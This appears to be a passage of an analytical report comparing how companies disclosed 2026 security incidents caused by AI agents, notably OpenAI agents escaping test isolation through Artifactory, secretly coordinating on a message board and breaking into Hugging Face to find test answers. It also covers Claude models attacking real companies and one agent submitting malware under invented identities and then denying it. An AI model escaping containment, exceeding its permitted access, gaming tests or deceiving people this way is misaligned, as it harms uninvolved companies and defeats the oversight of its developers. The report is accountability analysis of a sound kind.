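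Companies also have some choice over which day they announce a breach. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) estimated a median loss in market value of $347 million for announcements on days with an average amount of competing news, and $85 million on days one standard deviation busier. Announcing on a busier day could therefore reduce a company's loss by about three quarters.

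These figures show that companies would benefit from choosing busy days, but a smaller loss on such a day doesn't prove that anyone chose it. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, states in its press release *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022) that companies time announcements intentionally, but Foerderer and Schuetz write in their abstract only that strategic timing "might explain" why earlier studies of share prices disagree. If they are right, some of the small losses after voluntary disclosure, including the 0.72 percent that Amir, Levi and Livne measured, may reflect distracted investors as well as mild attacks. Foerderer advises leaving companies as little leeway over timing as possible, according to his university, TUM (2022).

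Public attention can also make companies more forthcoming. D'Arcy and Basoglu (2022), in *The Influences of Public and Institutional Pressure on Firms’ Cybersecurity Disclosures*, studied listed companies breached between 2005 and 2018. They used Google searches for a company to measure public pressure, and counted what it wrote about cybersecurity in 8-K filings, which tell investors about important events within days. Companies under more pressure after a breach disclosed more, especially when the attack came from outside. But companies generally disclosed less when others in their industry were breached, unless they had suffered an outside attack themselves.

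The weakness of D'Arcy and Basoglu's study is its measure of disclosure. Few 8-K filings exist solely to announce a breach, and many of the passages they counted describe general risks or security programmes. A higher count therefore does not necessarily mean that a company said more about its breach.

### What the notices say

US states require companies to write to people whose personal data a breach has exposed, and some states publish the letters. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) took a random sample of 161 letters from the first half of 2018 from Maryland's public database and coded each one for its content and presentation.

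| What the notice contained | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| Types of data exposed, which Maryland law requires | 94% |
| Cause of the breach | 93% |
| Date on which the company discovered the breach | 65% |
| Date or period of the breach itself | 64% |
| Hedging words such as "may" or "likely" that left it unclear whether the reader was affected | 70% |
| A statement that there was no evidence of misuse | 40% |
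| A clear statement that the breach had exposed the data | 14% |

Legal requirements seem to affect what notices disclose. Nearly every notice listed the types of data, but about a third left out the dates, which Maryland did not require. Eleven notices gave "unauthorized access" as the cause without specifying who had gained access or to what. The median notice was 1,575 words long, and 97 percent scored as difficult or fairly difficult to read.

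A company may hedge honestly, because it often doesn't know whether an intruder opened a particular file. A company that searched complete logs and one that kept no logs can both truthfully write that they have no evidence of misuse. Zou and colleagues had only the notices, so they could not tell these companies apart. They also did not test how readers reacted. Irregular said it had "no evidence" of a breach of customers' systems, and anyone who cannot see what it searched similarly cannot tell how thorough the search was.

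Jackson, Vanteeva and Fearon (2019), in *An Investigation of the Impact of Data Breach Severity on the Readability*, asked whether companies write less clearly when they have worse news. They analysed letters about 512 incidents at 281 US companies from 2012 to 2015 and scored each breach's severity on a scale of up to 10. More severe breaches came with longer letters, longer words, more complex phrasing and fewer numbers. The researchers interpret this as a possible attempt to hide bad news.

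But the effects are small. One extra point of severity made a letter about 5 percent longer (roughly 28 words in a typical letter of 580) and lengthened the average word by less than a fiftieth of a character. Severity and the four company characteristics in the basic analysis together explained less than 6 percent of the variation in any measure. When Jackson and colleagues looked only at the more severe half of the scale, severity no longer had a significant effect on the writing.

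The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an innocent explanation, which is that a serious breach takes more explaining. That accounts for the length better than for the missing numbers, because a serious breach usually gives a company more figures to report. Both this study and the one by Amir, Levi and Livne also call for caution because they measured severity with an index from the security industry.

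Research on corporate communication distinguishes concealing bad news from shifting the blame for it. Jackson and colleagues deliberately measured only concealment, so their results don't show how often a breached company blames a supplier or a customer. Outright denial also goes unmeasured, because a company that denies having had a breach sends no letter about it. Minimising is easier to count. Besides the 40 percent of notices that reported no evidence of misuse, Zou and colleagues mention an earlier analysis in which Veltsos found that 2 of 13 templates for breach notices suggested the lost data might never be used. Companies that start from such a template would be minimising the breach before investigating it.

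Annual reports provide some evidence of greater openness after severe breaches. Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022), in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, compared 279 annual observations of breached companies with 279 from similar companies that had not been breached. After a severe breach, companies wrote more about their cybersecurity risks than the comparison group did. Investors did not react significantly when a breached company expanded this disclosure, but its shares fell when it cut the disclosure back. Companies also added more when their security problems had received more media attention. All these breaches were already public, so the companies were in a similar position to a vendor that an AI developer has named.

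How candid the longer disclosures are depends on their content. Chen and colleagues measured quantity with a list of keywords, and an earlier study with a shorter list had found no increase. Lawyers also approve standard paragraphs that companies repeat every year. For this reason Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, categorised by hand 7,681 statements from 314 annual reports by 61 companies that ransomware had hit. They cite an earlier study by Peng and Li, who found that companies wrote more after an attack but found no evidence that the quality changed.

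### What carries over to AI-caused incidents

Of these findings, the percentages apply least well to AI-caused incidents, because most describe listed companies and many victims of such incidents may have no share price to measure. Adams and Moore show how much such samples leave out. They started with 946 ransomware incidents between 2018 and 2021 and had 61 companies left after removing duplicates and organisations that do not file US annual reports. A private start-up has no stock market investors to alarm, but losing one customer may matter far more to it than to a large listed company.

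The attackers in these studies were also mostly people, many of whom wanted to sell what they took. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test and would have had no reason to advertise the data, so a count of dark web offers would miss a break-in like that. There might be no letters to consumers either, because the state laws that require them apply to personal data, and an agent can do serious damage without touching any.

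The estimate that managers disclose an attack when suspicion of one reaches 40 percent should not be used to predict what a vendor will do after an AI developer publishes. The estimate depends on doubt about whether an attack happened, and a developer that names the vendor removes that doubt. In the period Amir, Levi and Livne studied, the outsiders who revealed attacks included customers, card companies and hackers, but none of the studies here includes an AI developer with its own record of the attack.

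Lin and She's findings about discovery dates may carry over in a weaker form. Anthropic told its victims about the break-ins on July 27, which created a record that they knew by that date. A vendor that receives such a message can't credibly report a later discovery to anyone who knows about the message. But it could still report the message as the first sign of trouble even if its own staff had seen an alarm weeks before.

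D'Arcy and Basoglu's results suggest that after the heavy publicity of July 2026, companies already publicly known to be victims should have disclosed more, while other companies in the same industries should have disclosed less. Outsiders could check the first prediction from published statements, but the second is much harder to check because most companies that stay quiet have nothing to report.

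The findings on wording probably apply best to AI-caused incidents. Vendors still face uncertainty, lawyers and worried customers when the intruder is an AI system, so their statements are likely to be hedged and to omit dates. Zou and colleagues had no independent account of each breach, so they could not tell which hedges were honest. In an AI-caused incident, the developer's transcripts sometimes make it possible to tell, because they record which files the agent opened and which commands it ran.

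## The July 2026 OpenAI intrusion as four companies told it

JFrog, Modal, Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account of the July break-in, and the accounts overlap enough to compare. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 also lists what its agents did between April 20 and July 19, mostly to the minute. Readers can therefore check a vendor's wording against a record the vendor did not write.

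OpenAI compiled that record about its own agents, so the record needs checking too. But many of the dates embarrass OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them.

### The sequence of events

The problem began in training, where agents with no permission to use the internet could still reach OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory. In May they began using it to leave notes for one another, which OpenAI calls the message board. By July the company was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

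The table follows OpenAI's report, with dates in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Took administrator-level control of Artifactory | An alert on June 27 led staff to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the run need not stop |
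| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover and shut that copy down |
| July 6–7 | | OpenAI brought a rebuilt copy online, reported a flaw to JFrog and restarted its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again; OpenAI attributes the renewed escape to a separate Artifactory flaw | |
| July 9 | Took over a test application run by a Modal customer and began storing files in an account at "Organization 1" | |
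| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | An alert on July 19 started an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face on July 20 |
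| July 21 | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI first reported a flaw to JFrog 41 days after agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet and ten days after they had taken control of it in June. The report covered the flaw that allowed the takeover. Fixing that flaw did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents had another way to reach the internet.

Hugging Face's evidence supports the part of this chronology that it covers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reproduces the company's count of roughly 17,600 agent actions between July 9 and 13. The busiest day by far was July 11, with 7,677 actions. OpenAI's list gives the same date for the first commands agents ran on Hugging Face's machines.

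The two records give different times for root access, meaning full control, on the outside test application. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered a command that agents ran with root access at 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI dates the first confirmed root access there to 11:34. The companies may have had different logs, or OpenAI may have wanted stronger proof before calling the access confirmed.

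Outside reviewers can vouch for only some of the rest. The investigation by staff of METR and Redwood Research covered June 26 to July 13, which excludes the sightings in late May and the discovery on July 19 and 20. METR (2026) explained that OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the reviewers' post except the general terms of the engagement. The reviewers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

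### JFrog and the first security event

JFrog published *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* on July 27, a day before OpenAI named Artifactory. JFrog was open about the zero-days that had let the agents out and credited the people who reported the flaws. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes JFrog linked to.

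In an August 5 update, JFrog wrote that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after "the first security event", but did not say which event it meant.

The claim is most plausible if we count from July 5, when OpenAI's responders opened a security incident at 19:50. They had a rebuilt Artifactory online by 01:16 the next morning and told JFrog about the takeover flaw the same day. OpenAI describes its changes as workarounds, such as blocking the vulnerable routes and removing a shared credential, and does not mention installing a patch from JFrog. JFrog may have supplied one by the evening of July 7, in which case OpenAI patched the flaw it knew about within two days.

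Even then, "fully patched" suggests more security than the system had. At 00:06 on July 8, about 52 hours after responders had opened the incident, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt Artifactory. JFrog could answer that a system is fully patched once it has every available patch, since nobody can patch an unknown flaw, and engineers do use the term that way. But a customer who reads it in a post about trust would probably not guess that the worst of the attack was still to come.

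The claim is false if measured from any earlier starting point. Agents took control of Artifactory on June 26, and OpenAI did not tell JFrog for ten days. The agents had first used Artifactory to reach the internet a month before that.

A later starting point hardly makes the two days fit OpenAI's account better. If the first event was the alert on July 19, the two days ran out around noon on July 21. OpenAI wrote that day that it was still working with the vendor on a patch and had begun removing Artifactory from the affected research environment, which would have left nothing there to patch. JFrog might have been counting from when OpenAI reported the later flaws, but OpenAI gives no date for that.

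The context of JFrog's claim makes the July 5 reading harder to defend. JFrog opens its update by praising a talk that OpenAI had just given at Black Hat, a security conference, and goes on to discuss "the full chain of events". Willison's timeline of that talk includes the May 26 escape. Anyone who had watched the talk would have known the chain began weeks before July 5, so "first" was at best a poor choice of word.

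JFrog can answer only for what it did after it was told of a problem, and nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that it was slow. It could have said only that it acted promptly, but it also wrote that OpenAI had disclosed the vulnerabilities "immediately". For the flaw reported on July 6, that is fair to OpenAI's responders, who had discovered the takeover only the day before. But JFrog's description leaves out the OpenAI team that had seen forbidden internet access in late May.

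The two-day figure also applies to only one customer. Other companies that ran their own Artifactory needed to know how long they had been exposed, which depended on when they could install a fix. JFrog's post directs them to version 7.161 but does not say when that version was released.

#### Three million GPU hours

JFrog wrote that the chain of events "took 3 million GPU hours to materialize". That equals about 340 years of running time on one GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. The number makes Artifactory's flaws look extremely hard to find.

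The figure may not measure this. JFrog does not explain what it includes, and OpenAI leaves it out of its technical report. If it covers the agents' whole workload, much of it went on the hacking tasks themselves and on failed attempts elsewhere. The agents were quicker in calendar time. OpenAI's first example of an agent attacking Artifactory to get online dates from May 8, and agents succeeded 18 days later.

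The effort needed to find a flaw also matters less once somebody has found it. Agents posted working methods on the message board, and others reused them. A criminal who obtained such a method would not need to spend the 3 million hours again.

This is a mild form of the incentive, described earlier, to blame an extraordinary attacker. JFrog used the agents' abilities to argue that speed of repair is now "the leading security factor". That argument favours a vendor that has to explain a flawed product but can advertise a quick repair. JFrog did not exaggerate the abilities themselves, since finding several zero-days in widely used software is impressive.

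#### Self-hosting

JFrog also stressed that OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own machines, where updates take more effort than in JFrog's cloud service. OpenAI did run its own copy, and said that copy had nothing to do with the cloud service. But slow updating did not let the agents out, because no update existed for the flaws they used. The cloud service may also have been affected, since JFrog's original post announced a fix for all customers, "self-hosted and cloud alike".

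JFrog's warning about credentials left where agents can find them was better supported. OpenAI had given its agents a shared Artifactory credential, which they used to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI's set-up therefore contributed to the incident, but the agents also needed a flaw in JFrog's product to reach the internet through Artifactory.

### Modal and its customer's endpoint

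Hugging Face's timeline of July 27 did not at first name the company whose servers the agents had used as their base. When Willison copied the wording the next day, it was still "a third-party provider's infrastructure". Reuters identified the provider as Modal on July 28, and some coverage described the breach too broadly. The Next Web's headline, for example, was *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, but the executive, Modal's technology chief Akshat Bubna, had confirmed only that agents had got into one customer's application.

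Modal gives its full position in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*. The open endpoint that Bubna blamed belonged to an application the customer had built to run strangers' code. Modal says that access without a login is never the default. The intruder ran code inside that customer's container, an isolated space for one program, and did not reach any other customer's work.

OpenAI's account agrees with Modal's on the most important points. OpenAI says its agents took control inside the container, and it found that they had not compromised the underlying platform. The two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI supports the second finding with a quote from Modal as well as its own investigation. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to protect Modal, since it could have shared the blame with a weak cloud platform.

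Modal's statement is a narrowing, as defined here, because it reduced "Modal was breached" to "a Modal customer was breached". It was also a fair correction, since Modal's other customers needed to know whether an intruder could cross from one container to another, and the evidence indicates that this one did not.

OpenAI's record includes details that Modal's note omits. Besides sending code to an application that accepted it, the agents obtained root access in the container, and by the evening of July 9 they had a permanent way to give it commands. They used the container to relay requests and publish results, and late on July 12 they connected it to Hugging Face's private company network. OpenAI's timeline also mentions that agents shared a key for the test application and a method for breaking into it. It gives no purpose for the key, which is a little odd if the endpoint required no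 login.

Modal also does not say whether its own staff or systems raised an alarm in the days when agents were using the container, although it recommends the monitoring tools it offers to customers in its note. There may have been nothing to notice, since the customer had invited strangers to run code.

Nobody has publicly identified the customer, so it has had no chance to reply. Axios reported a connection to CyberGym, a hacking test that Berkeley researchers built before they built ExploitGym. One of the researchers, Jingxuan He, told Bloomberg News he did not know who was responsible for the application, according to Claims Journal (2026).

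### How Hugging Face's account changed

Hugging Face was the first of the four to publish. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company had not finished checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

The eventual list was longer and included five customer datasets, an internal database and some source code repositories, according to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's later findings. OpenAI also listed credentials for Hugging Face's private network and messaging system. But the first disclosure had already made clear that the attack was serious, since it reported that the intruder had collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked servers). That is a reasonable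 amount to have published three days after the intrusion ended, with the investigation still open.

Hugging Face had found its published software packages clean, and OpenAI's report supports this. No altered code reached customers, but the agents were able to alter code. They changed a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, though the proposed change never went into use.

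Hugging Face also said it had found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. OpenAI later said that agents had placed stolen private data in a public dataset repository on Hugging Face. Whether that counts as tampering depends on who owned the repository.

The post is less direct about detection. Hugging Face credits its AI-assisted monitoring with catching the attack, then later lists among its improvements that a serious alert will now reach a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". OpenAI's agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. The change suggests that an alert went unanswered over the weekend, but the company does not say so there.

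#### The edits to the timeline

The detailed timeline followed on July 27, and Hugging Face then revised it. The company keeps its blog posts on GitHub, which stores earlier versions of files, and Dubach links to some of the changes.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noticed that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" the page on July 29 to state that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". Bubna had used almost the same words the day before, so Hugging Face probably adopted Modal's language. OpenAI's report later supported the change. The edit is visible on GitHub, but people who had read the page on Tuesday had no reason to check for it.

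A correction to the duration clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. Both figures fit the other evidence. The actions Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, and OpenAI dates the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on July 11.

Reporters had trouble with the two numbers. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes an opening sentence with "two and a half days", while Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* gives 4.5 days. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) presented the figures as a sequence in which an agent sat in the system for two and a half days before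 carrying out any of its 17,600 actions, which nobody at Hugging Face had claimed.

The July 30 edit covered the outside test application and the datasets. According to Dubach, Hugging Face now said that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym, that it had an endpoint the real CyberGym does not provide, and that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests. This fits what He told Bloomberg, and it matters to researchers whose test might otherwise have been blamed for a security hole in someone else's application. In its August report, OpenAI still called the program a "CyberGym application" without distinguishing it from the real CyberGym.

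The same edit weakened the language about what the agents had taken. It replaced wording that treated the five customer datasets as answer keys for the test with a statement that their names and files appeared to be connected to the test. On July 21, OpenAI had written more confidently of models breaking in to get "test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database".

The cautious wording looks more justified now. OpenAI's agents did copy private CyberGym files, including one of 731 megabytes, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents already had the answers they needed. They had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

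Most of these changes protected other people's reputations. They also made the account more accurate, so they are poor evidence that Hugging Face distorted anything. A better criticism is that the company revised a widely quoted page without making sure readers would notice.

One remaining gap is that Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on July 9, although OpenAI's agents had used the site before then. On May 13 one of them tried a Hugging Face login token that its owner had left exposed, and on May 26 others used such tokens to create a repository and run a small program on the site. In May the agents misused customers' accounts but did not break into Hugging Face's own systems, and OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in. Hugging Face built its timeline partly from the agents' logs on the outside application, which would not have covered May.

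Like JFrog, Hugging Face drew a lesson that suits its business. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack data because their safety filters classified the work as hacking, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready, and its platform distributes models of this kind. The advice may still be good, and the company said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

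### OpenAI's first post and its later report

OpenAI's July 21 post had the partnership title discussed earlier and ended with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. After describing how models had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is the statement in the post that has held up worst.

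The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network, although most readers would take "this" to mean the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert came six days after the break-in had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI's staff saw no connection at first and made one on July 20, after comparing notes with Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report states that the activity behind the alert was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Hugging Face discovered the break-in, though OpenAI's monitoring did catch OpenAI's agents doing something wrong.

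The July 21 post also left out the earlier warnings. OpenAI's responders had known since July 5 that agents had taken control of Artifactory. They had shut it down and reported a flaw to JFrog before the hacking tests restarted on July 7. A reader of the first post would think the agents had escaped once, without warning, from what OpenAI called "a highly isolated environment".

OpenAI had a decent excuse for leaving this out at first. It published one day after linking its agents to Hugging Face, called its findings preliminary and promised more. On July 24, under pressure from other AI executives, it told Fortune (2026) that a technical report would follow its review. The staff who wrote the post may not have known how the episodes were related. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen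 agents using it in May. Still, somebody at OpenAI knew about the July 5 takeover when the post went out, and the post could have mentioned it in one sentence.

Most of the evidence against the first post comes from OpenAI's own later report, which counts in the company's favour. Even so, OpenAI chose its words carefully in August. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which describes only a possibility. OpenAI admitted a failure in the summary published the same day, where it wrote that they "should have".

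Lawyers may have contributed to that, though there is no direct evidence. In July OpenAI introduced the security firm CrowdStrike as an external adviser that would help validate its findings. In August it said it had retained CrowdStrike and other experts "to assist counsel", the arrangement that Schwarcz and colleagues found to be common. OpenAI published far more than most companies in their study did, but it published its own report, not CrowdStrike's.

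#### Which models took part

OpenAI's July 28 update has a narrower problem. OpenAI wrote that "no models planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That is consistent with the technical report, but it excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out earlier that month. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied a small amount of private data. OpenAI had named the model in its original post, so it was not hiding it, but a customer who read only the update might have concluded that no product was involved.

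The sentence also covers only the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as its next model, Astra, but its later training was different.

OpenAI's report also reassures customers about its products. The models in the tests ran without the protections that OpenAI gives the public versions, and the company found that those protections could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI calls such experiments preliminary in one passage of the technical report but omits that word when it repeats the result in the summary. The claim may well be right, but outsiders would need the transcripts and the models to check it.

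#### Organization 1

OpenAI's report identifies one affected company only as "Organization 1." The company runs a platform for storing software files, and one of its users had left a login exposed on the internet. From July 9 to 13, OpenAI's agents used that user's account to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had affected the platform beyond that account.

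Outsiders cannot check that finding unless they know which platform to ask. OpenAI does not explain why it withheld the name, and Hugging Face must know it too, because the same account turned up in its investigation. OpenAI may have withheld the name to protect a platform that seems to have done nothing wrong. Modal's experience shows how quickly "an agent used a customer's account" can become "an agent breached the company".

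The three companies OpenAI named, however, had already identified themselves, and Organization 1 had not. Hugging Face announced its own break-in before OpenAI mentioned it. JFrog published its post a day before OpenAI named Artifactory, and Modal confirmed its part to Reuters a month before OpenAI's report named it. The theory of disclosure predicts this public silence from a vendor that stays unnamed, but one case proves little, and Organization 1 may have told its affected user privately.

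Withholding the name mainly hurts the platform's other users, who could otherwise check whether they had left logins exposed in the same way.

### The claims and the evidence

| Claim | Speaker | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was fully patched less than two days after "the first security event" | JFrog, August 5 | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory within hours of opening an incident on July 5. Agents had first escaped on May 26 and did so again on July 8 | Can hold only from July 5, and only for the flaw known then |
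| OpenAI disclosed the flaws "immediately" | JFrog, July 27 | OpenAI reported one flaw a day after its responders found the takeover, but another team had seen forbidden internet access in May | Fair to the responders, too generous to OpenAI |
| Speed of repair matters even more with self-hosted software | JFrog, August 5 | OpenAI did host its own copy, but no update existed for the flaws that agents used | True in general, but not what let the agents out |
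| The platform was not compromised, and a customer had left an endpoint open | Modal | OpenAI's investigation agrees, though it also quotes Modal | A narrowing and a fair correction |
| The intruder reached limited internal datasets and several credentials | Hugging Face, July 16 | Later findings added customer datasets, a database and source code | Incomplete, but openly provisional |
| An unknown third party ran the outside test application | Hugging Face, July 30 | A CyberGym researcher did not know who was responsible for it | Plausible, with the operator still unidentified |
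| OpenAI's team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | OpenAI, July 21 | The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in | Misleading |
| No models planned for upcoming release helped to exploit Hugging Face | OpenAI, July 28 | GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but OpenAI had already released it | Literally true, easy to misread |
| Agents affected only one user's account at "Organization 1" | OpenAI, August 26 | Hugging Face saw the same account, but the platform has no public name | Outsiders cannot check it |

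## Other incidents of 2026, from unnamed victims to victims that published

Four companies published accounts of the July break-in. Most other AI-caused security incidents of 2026 have only one public account, written by an AI developer or testing contractor about a victim that outsiders can't identify. Some affected organisations spoke publicly, but most were not businesses.

### The companies that Claude broke into

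In its July post, Anthropic described three break-ins across six test runs. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner. The model stole credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

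An Anthropic spokesperson declined to name the companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic also withheld most of the transcripts to protect the companies, which is reasonable because a company with weak passwords becomes an easier target once the weakness is public. But this left Anthropic as the only public source on how much damage its models had done.

Anthropic later reported more damage than it had at first. Its follow-up said that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which the July post had mentioned. It also said that the research model had broken into several neighbouring machines and their cloud accounts, and had planted a remote-control script. If the first company had been named in July, its customers might have asked about deleted records straight away. Instead, the correction depended on Anthropic volunteering it.

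In July, Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the research model, its newest, stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was a real company. The follow-up also weakened this evidence. Staff reran the model from that point many times, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the reruns, which no victim could have learned from its own logs.

Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected, but no victim seems to have spoken publicly. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* listing still identifies the PyPI victim only as "a security company". Anthropic published a transcript of that attack, so outsiders can at least check what the model did.

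### A contractor that four developers shared

Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. OpenAI, Meta and Google also reported break-ins during Irregular's tests, but the companies described the fault differently. Anthropic wrote of a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, which suggests that both got something wrong. OpenAI wrote of "a testing-environment misconfiguration" without saying who caused it. Willison quotes a Meta spokesperson calling it "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

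Press coverage could also shift the blame. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* attributes the internet access to a setup error on the partner's side, which is closer to Meta's version than to Anthropic's.

The limited evidence favours a shared fault. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Axios the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. This person is anonymous and may work for one of the parties, but an admission by Anthropic also suggests shared fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after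 the tests were over. Meta may have correctly identified who misconfigured the machines, but its sentence doesn't mention whether Meta had checked them.

#### What Irregular would not say

In early August a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients had the same problem. A spokesperson said an investigation was under way and the company could not "go into further details", according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues". Irregular declined to clarify whether "issues" meant faults in its test environments or undisclosed incidents.

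Irregular later told Axios that it had contacted all "relevant labs" in late July. Google learned of the Gemini break-ins at the end of that month, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular therefore appears to have known about a fourth affected client when it declined to answer on August 7, but the public didn't find out until September 18. If "issues" meant faults in the test environments, the statement may have been true, but anyone who took it to mean that no more incidents were to come was wrong.

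One of Google's reasons for not disclosing the break-ins was that Gemini had stopped by itself. Anthropic's reruns, which involved a different model, suggest that such a stop can be luck.

Another of Irregular's defensive statements is more credible. The spokesperson said the incidents had not involved "a sophisticated cyber action", which Martin contrasted with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went. Both can be right, because Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions but spent most of the session trying to get its package onto PyPI. This took persistence more than skill, and included searching for an email address and a phone number.

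#### Why nobody could give the total

Irregular had reasons to keep quiet about Google. Irregular's clients compete with one another and presumably expect confidentiality. Even a "yes" with no details might have identified Google, because few companies build models this capable and three of them had already disclosed incidents.

But Anthropic could search only its own transcripts, not Google's or Meta's, so each developer could report its own victims but not the total. Only Irregular could compare all the tests.

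OpenAI's case, Google's cases and one of Anthropic's each involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. If Irregular gave several clients the same exercise, models from different developers may have attacked the same company. There is no public evidence that this happened, but no single developer could rule it out. The developers' accounts add up to about nine victims, or fewer if some are the same company.

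A shared contractor can also repeat a mistake across clients. Anthropic's fourth case dates from January, and Gemini's break-ins happened in May. If somebody had noticed the January case and Irregular had warned its other clients, the later victims might have been spared.

Anthropic has since asked outside testers to isolate their test networks, verify that isolation before every evaluation, state which targets are in scope, and monitor runs as they happen. These steps should prevent many incidents, but the published list does not include warning a tester's other clients when something goes wrong.

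### The UK institute's report on its own test

The UK's AI Security Institute had no paying clients to protect when its own tests went wrong in late July. It found that agents had gone beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Mythos 5 found a real open-source project on GitHub, apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, and submitted malicious code to it. It then emailed the project's two maintainers under invented identities and set up a second account to vouch for the code. A user warned publicly that the code contained malware, and the agent denied it.

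AISI reported this on August 4, a week after the activity ended. It described the agents' attempts as "unsuccessful", which is true of the attempt to get the code accepted. But the technical paper, parts of which Willison reproduces, also shows that the suspicious user had tried out the code and that the agent briefly had access to that user's sandbox. By the strict definition, that was a security incident, not just an attempt. AISI disclosed the detail in its own diagram, but people who read only the summary would miss it.

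A public body may find it easier than a company to be this candid. AISI would also have struggled to keep the incident quiet, because the user's warning was already on GitHub.

### Affected organisations that spoke

Epoch AI gave the fullest account of any organisation in this group. Its incident report names the company involved and explains that the three events in October happened during an outside alignment evaluation. Outsiders would need Epoch AI's server logs or the agents' transcripts to confirm its finding that the agents accessed no private data.

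The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, sent heavy traffic and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool the foundation hosts. A company worried about how customers would react might have left out the failed attempts.

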